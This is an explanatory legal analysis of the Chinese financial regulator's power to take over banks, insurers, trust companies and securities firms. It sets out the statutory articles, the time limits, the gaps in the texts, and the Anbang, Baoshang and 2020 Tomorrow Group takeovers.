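# The legal basis for regulatory takeover (jieguan) of Chinese financial firms, and whether it could reach AI developers

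## What is a regulatory takeover in Chinese law?

A regulatory takeover (*jieguan*) is a financial regulator's decision to transfer the management of a bank, insurer or securities firm, for a limited time, from its managers to a group that the regulator appoints. It does less to a firm than the English word suggests, and does not by itself change who owns it. Chinese statutes have provided for takeovers since 1995, and regulators have used them on firms as large as Anbang, an insurance group, in 2018 and Baoshang Bank, a lender in Inner Mongolia, in 2019. The statutes apply to financial firms. Whether the state has, or could acquire, a similar power over other companies, including developers of artificial intelligence (AI), depends a good deal on what a takeover does to a firm.

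The basic provision is Article 64 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Commercial Banks* (the Commercial Bank Law), which allows the banking regulator to take over a bank that has, or is likely to have, a credit crisis that could seriously harm depositors. The regulator publishes a decision stating the bank's name, the reasons for the takeover, the body that will carry it out, and the term. From the day the decision takes effect, that body (the takeover group) has the power to manage the bank's business. The stated purpose is to protect depositors and restore the bank to normal operation. For this reason, *第10回東アジア倒産再建シンポジウム（ソウル）の報告* (Su, 2021), a conference paper on the role of Chinese regulators in financial insolvency, compares takeover to administration in British company law, where an outsider runs a troubled company in the hope of saving it.

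Article 64 provides that a takeover leaves the bank's debts and claims unchanged, so a depositor still has a claim on the same bank and a borrower still owes it money. The bank also remains a legal person. Article 4 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Commercial Banks* (2015), as most recently amended, makes a bank liable for its obligations with all its own property. Under Article 72, a bank can come to an end through dissolution, revocation or bankruptcy, but not through takeover. None of these articles makes the state liable for the bank's debts.

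The takeover articles transfer no shares to anyone, and the two-year limit applies to the period of management. *Closure of financial institutions in China*, which Zhu Jun wrote as a visiting fellow at the Bank for International Settlements, is therefore loosely worded where it says that the central bank cannot "own" a taken-over institution for more than two years. Su argues from the same articles that managing a bank does not include bringing in new investors or removing the old shareholders from the register, and that a takeover group doing either without express legal authority risks acting unlawfully. In practice, ownership has sometimes changed later. After the Anbang takeover, the insurance industry's protection fund acquired 98.23% of the group.

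A takeover is also temporary. Under Article 68, it ends when its term expires, the bank recovers, the bank merges with another, or a court declares the bank bankrupt.

### Takeover and the measures around it

Chinese financial law provides several other ways to deal with a failing firm, which differ mainly in who has the power to manage it.

| Measure | Who decides | Who then runs the firm | How it ends |
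|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover (*jieguan*) | The financial regulator | The takeover group | Recovery, end of the term, merger or bankruptcy |
| Rectification (*zhengdun*) | The financial regulator | The firm's own managers, under a supervising team | The firm corrects its violations and recovers, or a harsher measure follows |
| Custody (*tuoguan*) | The financial regulator | Another institution, for the business it receives | End of the arrangement, or a harsher measure |
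| Revocation (*chexiao*) | The financial regulator | A liquidation group that the regulator forms | Liquidation and the end of the firm, sometimes through a court |
| Bankruptcy | A court, with the regulator's consent | In a bank's liquidation, a group that the court forms and the regulator joins | Liquidation and the end of the firm; a reorganisation can instead save it |

The available measures vary by industry. Su finds rectification in the rules for insurers and securities firms but no equivalent in banking law, and traces custody to the Securities Law as it stood in 2014. Rectification has also become harder to distinguish from takeover. Su's translator notes that in recent rectifications the supervising team has tended to take charge itself, even though the managers formally keep their authority.

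Takeover differs more sharply from revocation, because a closed institution stops trading at once. Zhu's most detailed example is Guangdong International Trust and Investment Company, once China's best-known borrower on world capital markets. The central bank closed it on 6 October 1998. Three months of liquidation revealed assets of 21.5 billion yuan and liabilities of 36.2 billion, and in January 1999 its board decided to apply for bankruptcy. The purpose of a takeover is to restore a company to health, which nobody attempted between the closure and the board's decision.

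A regulator can use these measures one after another. Baoshang and Anbang both reached a court only after the administrative work was over. Su argues in *银行风险处置的公共选择考量与制度建构*, a 2023 article on the design of bank resolution, that by then most of a bank's valuable assets have gone elsewhere and the court has little left to do. Su's more basic objection, made in the earlier paper, is that the statutes contain no proper rules for moving a firm from one measure to the next, so the regulator chooses. Su would use the principle of proportionality to limit that choice, so that a regulator could not take over a firm when milder correction would have worked.

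### Why banks and insurers get special treatment

An ordinary Chinese company that cannot pay its debts falls under the *中华人民共和国企业破产法* (2006), the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law. Under Article 2, a company meets the test for liquidation if it cannot pay debts that are due and either its assets do not cover what it owes or it plainly lacks the means to pay. A court then has to accept the case, an administrator collects the claims, and creditors meet and vote. This can take a long time, which may be tolerable for a factory.

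A procedure that begins only once insolvency is proven usually comes too late for a bank. Depositors can ask for their money on any working day, while the bank has lent most of it out for years. Because only the first to withdraw are sure of getting all their money back, a rumour alone can start a run that empties a bank whose loans would have covered its debts in time. Other banks that have lent to it may then fail too. Chinese law therefore lets regulators step in before a firm is insolvent. Su gives speed as a main reason for separate rules, because the value of a bank's assets is unstable and quick handling helps preserve public confidence.

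The argument is different for insurers, whose policyholders do not normally rush to withdraw their money. A life insurer takes premiums now for promises that fall due decades later. If the insurer fails, a customer who has grown old or ill in the meantime may be unable to buy the same cover elsewhere, and a share of the liquidation proceeds is a poor substitute for a policy. These customers need somebody to keep their contracts in force.

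It is less obvious that the person who takes control must be a regulator. Su considers chain failures less of a danger in insurance and securities than in banking, and suggests that ordinary bankruptcy law, with some added judicial interpretation, could handle insurers and securities firms. Su says many countries reserve a special procedure for banks. In *Reflecting on China's Crisis Management and Market Exit Mechanism for Insurers*, Xu asks whether the exit of insurers should rest on the general bankruptcy system or be separate from it. The need for speed seems a strong argument for regulatory takeover of banks. For insurers the better argument is continuity, which a court-appointed administrator with the right powers could in principle provide.

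### Where the power came from and who holds it

The power dates from the original *Law of the People's Republic of China on Commercial Banks*, which was adopted on 10 May 1995 and took effect on 1 July. It gave the decision to the People's Bank of China (PBoC), then both central bank and bank supervisor. According to Zhu, the PBoC carried out its first takeover that year, at the Zhongyin Investment and Trust Company. SCMP's *GD Bank counts on new network*, a newspaper report from the period, is consistent with this account. It says Zhongyin failed in October 1995 and spent a year in the central bank's administrative custody before Guangdong Development Bank bought it. (The report also describes a "takeover" as the first of its kind in China, but appears to mean the purchase.) The legal basis for the PBoC's takeover is less certain, because Zhongyin was a trust company and the 1995 law covered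 commercial banks, with extensions to credit cooperatives and postal savings. Zhu cites that law for the central bank's takeover power in general, without explaining how it applied to a trust company.

The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), which the government set up in 2023, now decides whether to take over a bank or insurer. Its predecessors handled older cases. Bank supervision moved from the PBoC to a separate banking commission in 2003, when, according to Su, the prevailing theory held that a central bank could not both set monetary policy and supervise banks without a conflict of interest. An insurance commission already existed, and it took over Anbang in February 2018. Weeks later the legislature approved a merger of the two commissions into the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission (CBIRC), which the NFRA replaced. These reorganisations did not change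 the takeover power, because the Commercial Bank Law assigns it to the State Council's banking regulator without naming an agency. China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* still lists the power among the main provisions of the law's 2015 version.

The PBoC kept responsibility for the stability of the financial system, and it lends to institutions in trouble. It also still acts alongside the regulator in large cases. Central Banking's *PBoC takes over city commercial bank in bid to stop contagion* reports that the PBoC and the CBIRC jointly announced the Baoshang takeover on 24 May 2019 and called it the first takeover of a bank since 1998. The 1998 case was presumably Hainan Development Bank, which Zhu counts as a closure, so even officials do not always use "takeover" strictly.

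The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) has the equivalent role for securities firms. Provincial governments matter because many small lenders are local. Local governments owned some of the institutions that failed in the 1990s. Zhu writes that these governments were responsible for rescuing those institutions with capital or short-term funds, and that they sometimes served on the liquidation team.

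The Central Financial Commission, a Communist Party body above the regulators, has set financial policy and coordinated the agencies since 2023. The takeover articles of the Commercial Bank Law do not mention it. However, Article 2 of the December 2025 draft revision of the related Banking Supervision Law, *中华人民共和国银行业监督管理法(修订草案)* (2025), would explicitly require bank supervision to uphold the Party's leadership and carry out its decisions.

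### The ranks of law and the path of a bill

Chinese legal rules form a hierarchy, and a lower rule may not contradict a higher one. The Constitution is at the top, followed by laws, which only the National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee can pass. Administrative regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below laws, and rules from ministries and agencies such as the NFRA rank below those regulations.

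Provisions on failing financial firms exist at each level of Chinese law below the Constitution. The highest of these levels is laws, which include the Commercial Bank Law and the Insurance Law. Next are State Council regulations, including one from 2008 on handling risk at securities companies and one from 2015 on deposit insurance. Below these are agency rules, such as a 2004 banking commission measure, described by Su, that sorted banks into three classes by capital. Sound banks faced demands such as better risk controls, weaker banks faced limits on dividends and business, and the weakest faced a change of management, takeover or closure.

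Rank matters because the Legislation Law, which governs lawmaking, reserves certain subjects for laws, including the basic system of finance and the expropriation or requisition of non-state property. An agency cannot give itself a new power in these areas through its own rules. The State Council had more latitude to make rules after 1985, when the NPC gave it general authority to do so on economic reform, but the NPC withdrew that authority at its 2026 session, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026).

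Most financial bills go to the Standing Committee, which meets roughly every two months. The revision of the PBoC's governing law illustrates the early stages. The State Council approved the draft on 21 May 2026, according to NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar June 2026* (2026). The Council of Chairpersons, the Standing Committee's leadership, sets the agenda and dates of each session, and it put the draft on the agenda for June. The PBoC's governor, Pan Gongsheng, explained the draft to lawmakers at its first reading in that session, according to Xinhua's *China mulls revising central bank law to improve macro-prudential framework* (2026).

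After a first reading, the legislature normally publishes the draft for comment, and the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee works on revisions. The second reading can come much later. Lawmakers first received a revision of the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law in September 2025 and began reviewing the second draft, which added a section on consultation before restructuring, in August 2026 (dates from Xinhua, *China mulls 2nd draft revision on enterprise bankruptcy law*, 2026). Bills normally get three readings, but the Standing Committee may vote after one or two if a bill is narrow or agreement is broad.

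Legislators vote on a draft law at a session's closing meeting, and the president then signs an order promulgating it. Both steps took place on 26 June 2026 for the revised trademark law, according to Xinhua's *China's top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2026). A draft gives a regulator no new power until it is promulgated, and a promulgated law may take effect later, as the 1995 Commercial Bank Law did.

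## What do the laws in force let the regulator do?

China has no single takeover statute. The Commercial Bank Law covers takeovers of banks and the Insurance Law covers takeovers of insurers, each in five articles, while a State Council regulation covers securities firms in much more detail. The Banking Supervision Law, which sets out the banking regulator's powers, adds further tools and extends the takeover power to trust companies. All of these texts let the regulator replace a firm's management by administrative decision, without first going to court. They differ in what must go wrong before the regulator can take over a firm, and in how fully they describe what the takeover group may do.

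### Banks

Article 64 of the Commercial Bank Law permits, but does not require, the regulator to take over a bank when an actual or possible credit crisis (*xinyong weiji*) seriously affects depositors' interests.

English versions of this test differ on whether the crisis is already harming depositors. China Justice Observer's *Commercial Banking Law*, a short summary, describes a crisis that "will have serious effects" on them. The translation of the *Banking Supervision Law of the People's Republic of China (2006 Amendment)* (2006) puts nearly the same Chinese words in the present tense, describing a crisis that "seriously impairs" their interests. The original supports either version because Chinese verbs carry no tense. The future tense makes better sense, since a crisis that has not happened can hardly have harmed depositors.

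The law does not define "credit crisis". The phrase could cover a run, a missed payment to another bank, or a loss of confidence that has not yet cost anybody money. Su warns that a regulator might abuse such a loosely defined power, or might have too little incentive to use it and let a troubled bank carry on. Su would define the crisis by the bank's balance sheet, the liquidity of its assets and the regulator's capital standards, but accepts, when discussing milder supervisory measures, that a capital ratio alone misses some of a bank's risks.

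Under Article 65, the regulator both decides on the takeover and organises it. The published decision need only state the bank's name, the reasons, the takeover group and the term. The article does not require a hearing, a summary of the evidence or a list of the group's powers. It also sets no qualifications for the group's members, so the regulator seems free to appoint its own officials, central bank staff or outside professionals.

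Article 66 gives the group the bank's "powers of operation and management" (*jingying guanli quanli*) from the day the regulator puts the decision into effect. The chapter doesn't describe the group's powers any further, but on an ordinary reading the phrase covers lending, collecting debts, paying staff and signing contracts.

Article 67 allows the regulator to extend a takeover when its term expires, as long as the whole takeover lasts no more than two years. The article sets no minimum for the first term and no limit on the number of extensions. It also sets no conditions for an extension, so the regulator does not have to show that the bank still needs outside management.

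Under Article 68, a takeover ends when its term expires, when the bank recovers, or when the bank is merged or declared bankrupt. The article does not list revocation of the bank's licence, although Article 70 provides for a liquidation group when the regulator closes a bank this way. The liquidation group would presumably replace the takeover group, but no article provides for the handover. Article 68 also does not specify who decides whether a bank has recovered. In practice it must be the regulator, and under Article 71 a court also needs the regulator's consent before declaring a bank bankrupt.

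The bankruptcy exit in Article 68 is also awkwardly timed, because it applies only once a court declares the debtor bankrupt. The court accepts the case some time before that, and a successful reorganisation never reaches a declaration. As the article is worded, a takeover could therefore continue while a bankruptcy case was under way.

### Counting the two years

To see how these articles work together, suppose the NFRA publishes a decision on 10 May 2027 to take over a hypothetical lender, Bank A, for one year starting on 12 May. Bank A's managers keep their powers on 10 and 11 May. A regulator would normally avoid such a delay, because the announcement could start a run. The takeover group takes charge on 12 May, and its first term runs to the end of 11 May 2028.

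In early May 2028 Bank A is still short of capital, and the NFRA extends the takeover by six months, to 11 November 2028. In November it may extend again, because Article 67 limits the total length of a takeover but not the number of extensions. It cannot extend past 11 May 2029, counting the first day of the takeover. The Civil Code's general rule for periods in civil law excludes the first day, which would make the limit 12 May, so a careful regulator would finish by 11 May.

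After that, Article 68 ends the takeover and the group loses its power to manage Bank A, even if the bank has not recovered. The article does not prescribe what comes next. Control of a bank still in trouble would return to its managers and directors, unless the NFRA had already arranged a merger, closed the bank or consented to its bankruptcy. The better reading is that the NFRA gets only one two-year period for the same crisis, because a second would make the limit meaningless, although no article expressly forbids it to publish a new takeover decision immediately.

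### What the Banking Supervision Law adds

The Commercial Bank Law's takeover chapter contains no milder step for the regulator to try first. The Banking Supervision Law provides several in Article 37, for banks that break the rules on prudent operation, which cover matters such as capital, loss reserves and dealings with related parties. The regulator, or its provincial office, begins by ordering the bank to correct the breach by a deadline. If the bank misses the deadline, or its conduct seriously threatens its stability and its customers, the regulator can:

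- suspend some of its business and refuse to approve new business or branches
- restrict dividends and transfers of assets
- order it to replace directors and senior managers, or limit their powers
- order a controlling shareholder to transfer its shares, or limit the rights of the shareholders concerned

The bank reports to the regulator once it has made the corrections. If a re-inspection finds that the bank now meets the rules, the regulator must lift the measures within three days.

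Article 38 repeats the takeover power, but it protects a bank's "other clients" as well as its depositors, and it lets the regulator promote a restructuring (*cucheng chongzu*) instead. The verb *cucheng* means to help bring something about, which suggests that the regulator may encourage a merger or look for an investor, but that the parties still have to agree to the deal. For the procedure, Article 38 refers to other laws and State Council provisions, which for a commercial bank means going back to Articles 64 to 68.

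Article 40, the more practical addition, lets the regulator require a bank's directors, senior managers and other staff to perform their duties as it directs once it has taken over, restructured or closed the bank. They lose control of the bank but are not free to leave, which helps a takeover group that does not yet know where the loans and records are.

Two stronger measures apply to those directly responsible for the bank's troubles, with the approval of the regulator's head. The regulator can have the border authorities stop them leaving China, if their departure would cause the state a serious loss. It can also ask the judicial authorities to bar them from transferring their property. (The English translation applies this second measure to the bank's property, but the grammar of the Chinese text points to the individuals.)

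Article 5 of the law forbids local governments, some of which own the small banks in question, from interfering with the regulator's lawful work. Article 13 requires them to cooperate when the regulator handles a bank's risks. Under Article 43, the regulator's own staff face disciplinary sanctions if they break the rules when taking measures against a bank.

### Trust companies

The Banking Supervision Law, in effect since 2004, largely removed the doubt in the Zhongyin case about the legal basis for taking over trust companies. Article 2 extends the law's rules on banks to trust companies, finance companies, leasing companies and some others, so the NFRA can use Article 38 on them.

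The procedure for taking over a trust company is less clear. Article 38 leaves the procedure to other texts, and the takeover chapter of the Commercial Bank Law does not cover trust companies, so neither law expressly applies the two-year limit to them. A regulator could follow the bank articles by analogy, and probably should, but a trust company's shareholders could not cite an article requiring it to.

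Agency rules add some detail. The NFRA issued revised measures for trust companies on 11 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (Mok 2025, *National Financial Regulatory Administration, Measures for the Administration of Trust Companies*). The consultation draft of April 2025 contained a new chapter on risk resolution and market exit, and specified how major shareholders should support a troubled company (law firm analysis by Xu Yuzhou, Wang Jie, Tang Linjia and colleagues 2025, *《信托公司管理办法》（征求意见稿）对信托公司带来的新影响*). The final version also allows trust companies to apply to the industry's protection fund company for liquidity loans (陈 2025, *新修订《信托公司管理办法》正式发布 2026年起实施*). Because the measures rank below the Banking Supervision Law, they can set out how to carry out a takeover that the law already permits, but they cannot expand the takeover power.

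### Insurers

The Insurance Law has a longer sequence of measures. If an insurer's solvency is inadequate, Article 138 requires the regulator to supervise it more closely and allows ten measures. For example, the regulator can limit dividends, executive pay and advertising, or order the insurer to raise capital, transfer insurance business or stop accepting new business.

Different faults lead to rectification. Under Article 139, the regulator orders an insurer to correct the problem by a deadline if it has not set aside the required reserves, has not reinsured as required by law, or has seriously broken the rules on investing its funds. If the insurer misses the deadline, Article 140 allows the regulator to form a rectification group from insurance professionals and selected company staff. The published decision must name the group's members, which the Commercial Bank Law does not require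 for a takeover.

While the group supervises the managers, the insurer's existing business continues, although the regulator may stop part of it or forbid new policies. The rectification ends once the group reports that the insurer has recovered and the regulator approves. If the insurer's condition worsens, the regulator can take it over.

The insurance regulator can also take over an insurer without an earlier rectification. Article 144 of the Insurance Law allows this if the company's solvency is seriously inadequate, or if the company has broken the Insurance Law and harmed the public interest in a way that has seriously endangered its solvency or may do so. An insurer can therefore lose its management while it still has enough capital, if its unlawful conduct puts that capital at risk. The regulator relied on this kind of danger when it took over Anbang.

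The CBIRC's *保险公司偿付能力管理规定* (2021) defines solvency as an insurer's ability to meet its obligations to policyholders, and measures it in three ways. The core ratio divides the insurer's highest-quality capital by the minimum capital it must hold. The comprehensive ratio divides all its qualifying capital by the same minimum, so an insurer with 6 billion yuan against a minimum of 10 billion has a ratio of 60%. The third measure is an overall risk rating, which the regulator gives each insurer. The Insurance Law sets no ratio at which a shortfall becomes "serious", so the regulator must judge that. An insurer can dispute the judgment by arguing about the figures, but a bank accused of a possible credit crisis may have no figures to argue about.

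The Insurance Law has few rules for what happens once a takeover starts. Article 145 lets the regulator decide the membership of the takeover group and the method of the takeover, and requires it to announce both. The law has no equivalent of Article 66 of the Commercial Bank Law, so it never states that the group exercises the company's management powers. The group's authority to do so has to rest on the word "takeover" and the regulator's announcement. Article 144 does provide, as the banking law does, that the insurer's debts and claims stay the same.

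Article 146 sets the same limit of two years, including extensions. If the company has recovered when the term expires, the regulator ends the takeover under Article 147 and announces it. If an insurer under takeover or in rectification meets the general bankruptcy test, Article 148 lets the regulator apply to a court for reorganisation or liquidation. For banks, the regulator's right to apply comes from Article 134 of the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law. If an insurer has neither recovered nor met the bankruptcy test after two years, the regulator may be able to close it under Article 149, but only if it has lost its licence for unlawful business, or if its solvency is below the required standard and leaving it open would seriously harm the market and the public interest.

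The regulator has broader powers over individuals in insurance than in banking. Article 153 allows exit bans and requests to block property transfers during rectification, takeover or liquidation, and whenever an insurer faces a major risk. The regulator can stop a director leaving the country even if no loss to the state is threatened.

### Securities firms

A short provision of the Securities Law lets the regulator take over securities firms. Su cites it as Article 153, using the law's 2014 numbering, which has since changed, and describes its grounds as unlawful business and the resulting risks, market disorder and investor losses. The State Council's *证券公司风险处置条例* (2008, amended 2016 and 2023), a regulation on handling risk at securities companies, gives the fullest description of a takeover of any rule in force. It also applies to futures companies by analogy.

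The regulation sets out measures of increasing severity. If the CSRC finds a major hidden risk, it may send a team to monitor a firm's payments, contracts, staffing and use of its official seals. If the firm's risk indicators break the rules and it does not correct them in time, the CSRC may suspend some or all of its business for up to three months for rectification. This is harsher than rectification of an insurer, whose existing business normally continues.

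Article 8 then lists five grounds for placing a firm's client business, such as brokerage, in the custody of another institution:

- Its governance is in disorder and its management out of control.
- It has misappropriated client assets and cannot make up the loss itself.
- It has repeatedly failed to settle trades, or has failed to settle large amounts.
- Its risk indicators break the rules and it is in a major financial crisis.
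- Some other circumstance may affect its ability to continue operating.

The CSRC may take over the whole firm on the same grounds as custody only if the circumstances are serious. The last ground is so general, though, that the list does little to limit the CSRC.

The decision takes effect when the CSRC announces it, and the CSRC must also post it at the firm's premises. If Bank A had been a securities firm, its takeover would have begun on 10 May 2027, two days earlier. The term is normally no more than 12 months. The CSRC may extend it by up to 12 months, but only if continuing is truly necessary, a condition that the banking and insurance laws lack.

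Article 11 of the regulation answers several questions that those laws leave open. The CSRC appoints professionals to the takeover group, and its head takes over the powers of the firm's legal representative, the person who can bind a Chinese company by signature. The shareholders' meeting, the board of directors, the supervisory board and the managers all stop performing their functions. The group must then:

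- take possession of the firm's property, seals, accounts and documents
- decide matters of management
- keep the brokerage business running lawfully and improve internal controls
- check the firm's property, and preserve and recover its assets
- control its risks and propose a plan to resolve them
- investigate unlawful acts by its personnel
- perform any other duties that the CSRC sets

Su writes that the banking, insurance and securities rules all provide only that the takeover group exercises management powers. This is right for banks, but the Insurance Law provides less than that, and Su's description leaves out most of Article 11.

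The regulation gives the group no express power to sell the firm's business or bring in new shareholders. New investment and mergers belong to a separate measure, administrative restructuring, which can also involve changes in shareholding or debt. The CSRC may use this measure if the firm's financial information is true and complete, a provincial government or another party supports it, and there is a workable plan. The restructuring normally lasts up to 12 months and can be extended by six. The CSRC "coordinates and guides" it, and the regulation does not specify whether existing shareholders must consent.

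The rules for ending a takeover of a securities firm are clearer than those in the other regimes. A firm that recovers may resume normal business with the CSRC's approval. If it does not recover but can pay its debts, the CSRC withdraws its securities licence. If it cannot pay, or needs money from the investor protection fund, the CSRC must close it and appoint a group to wind up its affairs. Once the CSRC approves the plan, that group can transfer the trading systems and other assets needed for brokerage by tender or another open process. The CSRC can also apply directly to a court to have an insolvent firm reorganised.

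Under the regulation, a manager who refuses to hand over the seals or accounts also faces a fine of one to two times annual income, or two to five times in serious cases. The takeover group must act diligently and loyally, and the CSRC may not appoint anyone with an interest in the outcome. Shareholders and creditors with evidence that the group is breaking its duties can complain to the CSRC, which may correct or replace the group. This safeguard is modest because the CSRC appointed the group in the first place, but the banking and insurance articles contain no equivalent.

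### The regimes compared

The table sets out only what the texts above provide.

| Firm | Trigger | Decision-maker | Time limit | Powers listed | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Actual or possible credit crisis that seriously affects depositors | NFRA | Two years in total | General management powers | Expiry, recovery, merger or declaration of bankruptcy |
| Insurer | Seriously inadequate solvency, or unlawful conduct that harms the public interest and seriously endangers solvency or may do so | NFRA | Two years in total | None; the regulator sets the method | Recovery at the end of the term, or an application to court |
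| Securities firm | A serious case of one of five grounds, including misuse of client assets | CSRC | Normally 12 months, plus up to 12 | Six specific duties and a catch-all; shareholders' meeting and board suspended | Return to business, restructuring, loss of licence, closure or court |
| Trust company | As for banks, but including harm to other clients | NFRA | None in the Banking Supervision Law | None in that law | None in that law |

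The time limits are nearly uniform, and the real differences lie in the triggers and the powers.

### Gaps in the texts

All the triggers leave the regulator a great deal of discretion. There is a good case for some of it, because firms fail in ways that legislators do not foresee, and a precise test could delay the regulator's response to a run. Su's worry about inaction is harder to dismiss. Keeping the present discretion but adding a capital threshold at which the regulator must act would address that worry without slowing the response to a run. It would do little to restrain a regulator that acted too readily.

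Neither the Commercial Bank Law nor Article 38 of the Banking Supervision Law requires the regulator to try the milder measures in Article 37 before taking over a bank. The Insurance Law does not make rectification a condition of takeover either. Letting the regulator skip milder measures is sensible when a bank faces a sudden run, but harder to defend when a bank has declined over several years and an order to stop paying dividends or replace the chief executive might have been enough. The takeover articles do not mention proportionality, the principle Su relies on.

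The powers of a bank's shareholders during a takeover are less certain. Under Article 17 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Commercial Banks (2015 Amendment)* (2015), the Company Law governs a bank's internal organs, and the Company Law reserves decisions on capital and mergers to the shareholders' meeting. Article 66 transfers management powers without suspending that meeting. The natural reading is that shareholders can still meet and vote, and that the takeover group needs their vote to issue new shares or merge the bank. Articles 24 and 25 also require the regulator's approval for changes in registered capital, mergers and changes among holders of more than 5%, but that approval does not obviously replace the vote.

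The securities regulation gives this reading some support, because the State Council expressly provided in it for suspending the shareholders' meeting. That support is limited because a different body adopted the banking law, in 1995. Even for securities firms, Article 11 of the regulation suspends the meeting but gives the takeover group only management powers, so it remains unclear who could approve an increase in a firm's capital during a takeover.

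The regulator has some power to change who owns a bank. Article 37 of the Banking Supervision Law lets it limit the rights of the shareholders concerned, possibly including their voting rights, and order a controlling shareholder to transfer its shares. Article 151 of the Insurance Law allows a similar order against a shareholder who has used related-party transactions to damage an insurer and endanger its solvency, and who refuses to correct the problem.

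These orders require a breach of the rules, so a small investor who has done nothing wrong is not an obvious target. They also leave the sale to the shareholder. If a bank's controlling shareholder refuses to sell, Article 46 of the Banking Supervision Law provides for a fine of 200,000 to 500,000 yuan on the bank. No article lets the takeover group sell the shares itself or sets a price for them.

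The laws in force contain no power to write down shares or debts in a takeover. The banking, insurance and securities rules each provide that a takeover leaves the firm's debts and claims unchanged, so a takeover group that cancelled part of a creditor's claim on its own authority would contradict them. That provision does not clearly protect shares, because a shareholder's stake is not a debt. But the group would still need legal authority to cancel shares, and Su's objection to removing shareholders without express authority also applies to cancelling their shares.

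Su notes that China had no insolvency procedure for financial holding companies, so regulators had to deal with a failing group under a separate law for each line of business. A group with a bank, an insurer and a brokerage could need three takeover decisions from two regulators, on three grounds. The securities regulation allows the CSRC to include affiliates whose assets, staff, finances or business have become mixed with a securities firm's, but only after it has closed the firm.

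The legislature's comparison of the old and new text, published with the December 2025 draft revision of the Banking Supervision Law (*中华人民共和国银行业监督管理法(修订草案)*), confirms several of these gaps for banks. It marks as additions a rectification stage, a list of the takeover group's duties, and powers to dispose of a bank's business and write down its shares and debts.

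## How have regulators used the power, and did practice go beyond the text?

Between 2018 and 2020 Chinese regulators took over Anbang, then Baoshang Bank, and then nine firms linked to the Tomorrow Group, a private financial conglomerate. They stayed fairly close to the statutes on the grounds and dates of the takeovers, but went beyond the takeover articles in what they did with the firms. Those articles provide for managing a company, but the regulators also moved businesses to new companies, replaced shareholders and left some creditors with less than they were owed. They usually had some other legal basis for these steps, though it was not always secure.

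### The notices

| Firms | Regulator and power | Stated ground | First term | Extended to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anbang Insurance Group | Insurance commission; Insurance Law, Article 144 | Breaches of insurance rules that might seriously harm its ability to pay | One year from 23 February 2018 | 22 February 2020 | New group bought the main subsidiaries; liquidation of the old one |
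| Baoshang Bank | CBIRC, jointly announced with the PBoC; Commercial Bank Law and Banking Supervision Law | "Serious credit risks" | One year from 24 May 2019 | 23 November 2020 | Business moved to other banks; bankruptcy |
| Four insurers and two trust companies | CBIRC; Insurance Law, Article 144, and Banking Supervision Law, Article 38 | Poor governance, concealed ownership | One year from 17 July 2020 | 16 July 2022 | Varied; a new insurer took the business of one, Tianan Property Insurance |
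| Two securities firms and a futures firm | CSRC; regulation on risk at securities companies | Concealed controllers or shareholdings, mismanagement | One year from 17 July 2020 | 16 July 2022 | One sold to a state-owned company; two returned to normal management |

The stated ground for taking over Anbang fits the statute best. According to DW's *Beijing takes over Anbang insurance* (2018), the regulator found violations that might "severely impair its ability to pay back debts". This is close to the second ground in Article 144, unlawful conduct that endangers solvency.

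Article 144 also requires harm to the public interest, a term the law does not define. Chen Sheng, Wang Deming, Miao Jianyi and colleagues of the law firm Dacheng, writing in *金融合规政策解读*, a collection on financial compliance, interpret it through the Civil Code's concept of public order, which includes financial order. On that reading, trouble at almost any large insurer would meet the requirement. The lawyers also question whether a possible threat to solvency should be enough by itself to justify a takeover, and point to Japan, which built a more detailed early-warning system from 1998 after life insurers ran into trouble.

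The Baoshang notice used looser language than the statutes. Xinhua's *China's Baoshang Bank taken over for 1 year* (2019) gives the ground as "serious credit risks", and a translation on Futu, a brokerage's news site, shows that the regulators relied on the "relevant provisions" of the two banking laws. Those laws require an actual or possible credit *crisis* that seriously affects depositors. Credit risk ordinarily means the risk that borrowers will not repay, which every bank has. In its public defence, quoted by Central Banking, the central bank came closer to the statutory test and spoke of acting only when a "credit crisis" threatens. The regulators probably had a ground that the law lists but described it badly.

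The 2020 takeovers are harder to assess. The CBIRC stated in its notice that the insurers had met the conditions in Article 144 and the trust companies those in Article 38. Life Insurance International, a trade publication, citing Reuters, reported that the reason was poor governance, including concealment of shareholders and ultimate owners. Neither provision lists poor governance as a ground. Concealed ownership would justify taking over an insurer only if it harmed the public interest and endangered solvency, and a trust company only if it was part of an actual or possible credit crisis.

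The CSRC's takeovers were easier to justify. *Securities regulator takes over three companies* (Zhou, 2020) reports that the CSRC gave much the same faults as its reason. The first ground for takeover in the securities regulation is disordered governance with management out of control, so the CSRC did not need to connect hidden ownership to a shortage of money, although it still had to consider the case serious.

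### Who ran the firms

The takeover decision for Anbang, as quoted by the Dacheng lawyers, transferred all the functions of the shareholders' meeting, board of directors and supervisory board to the takeover group. It required the group's consent for every payment, asset sale and public statement, and for any contract outside traditional insurance. It also made the group's head Anbang's legal representative. That was He Xiaofeng, a department director at the insurance commission, according to Caixin's *Anbang Assigned State Overseer* (2018).

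The Insurance Law does not provide for suspending the shareholders' meeting. The regulator's best argument for doing so is Article 145, which lets it decide how to carry out a takeover. But managing a company is different from exercising its shareholders' voting rights. This matters because a takeover group that holds the meeting's functions can approve new capital without asking the shareholders.

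For securities firms, the State Council's regulation suspends shareholders' meetings, and the CSRC followed it at Guosheng Securities and Guosheng Futures. Even there, directors of the listed parent company, 国盛金控, disagreed about whether it still controlled the brokerage. In the company's profit forecast, *2020 年前三季度业绩预告* (2020), director Zhao Cen refused to vouch for the figures. Zhao argued that the parent had lost control of the brokerage under Chinese accounting standards and should have stopped including it in the group accounts by 1 August 2020 at the latest. The rest of the board stood by the forecast. Zhao's argument seems stronger, because a shareholder that cannot vote or appoint directors controls very little.

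Regulators also brought in other companies to do much of the work of running the firms. China Construction Bank ran Baoshang's business as custodian. China Pacific Insurance's property insurance arm formed a custody group for Tianan Property Insurance (Tianan) at the takeover group's request and worked under that group's guidance, according to 阿思達克's *中國太保(02601.HK)子公司接管天安財險*, a Hong Kong market report. The Dacheng lawyers explain that takeover groups had too few people to run the firms themselves.

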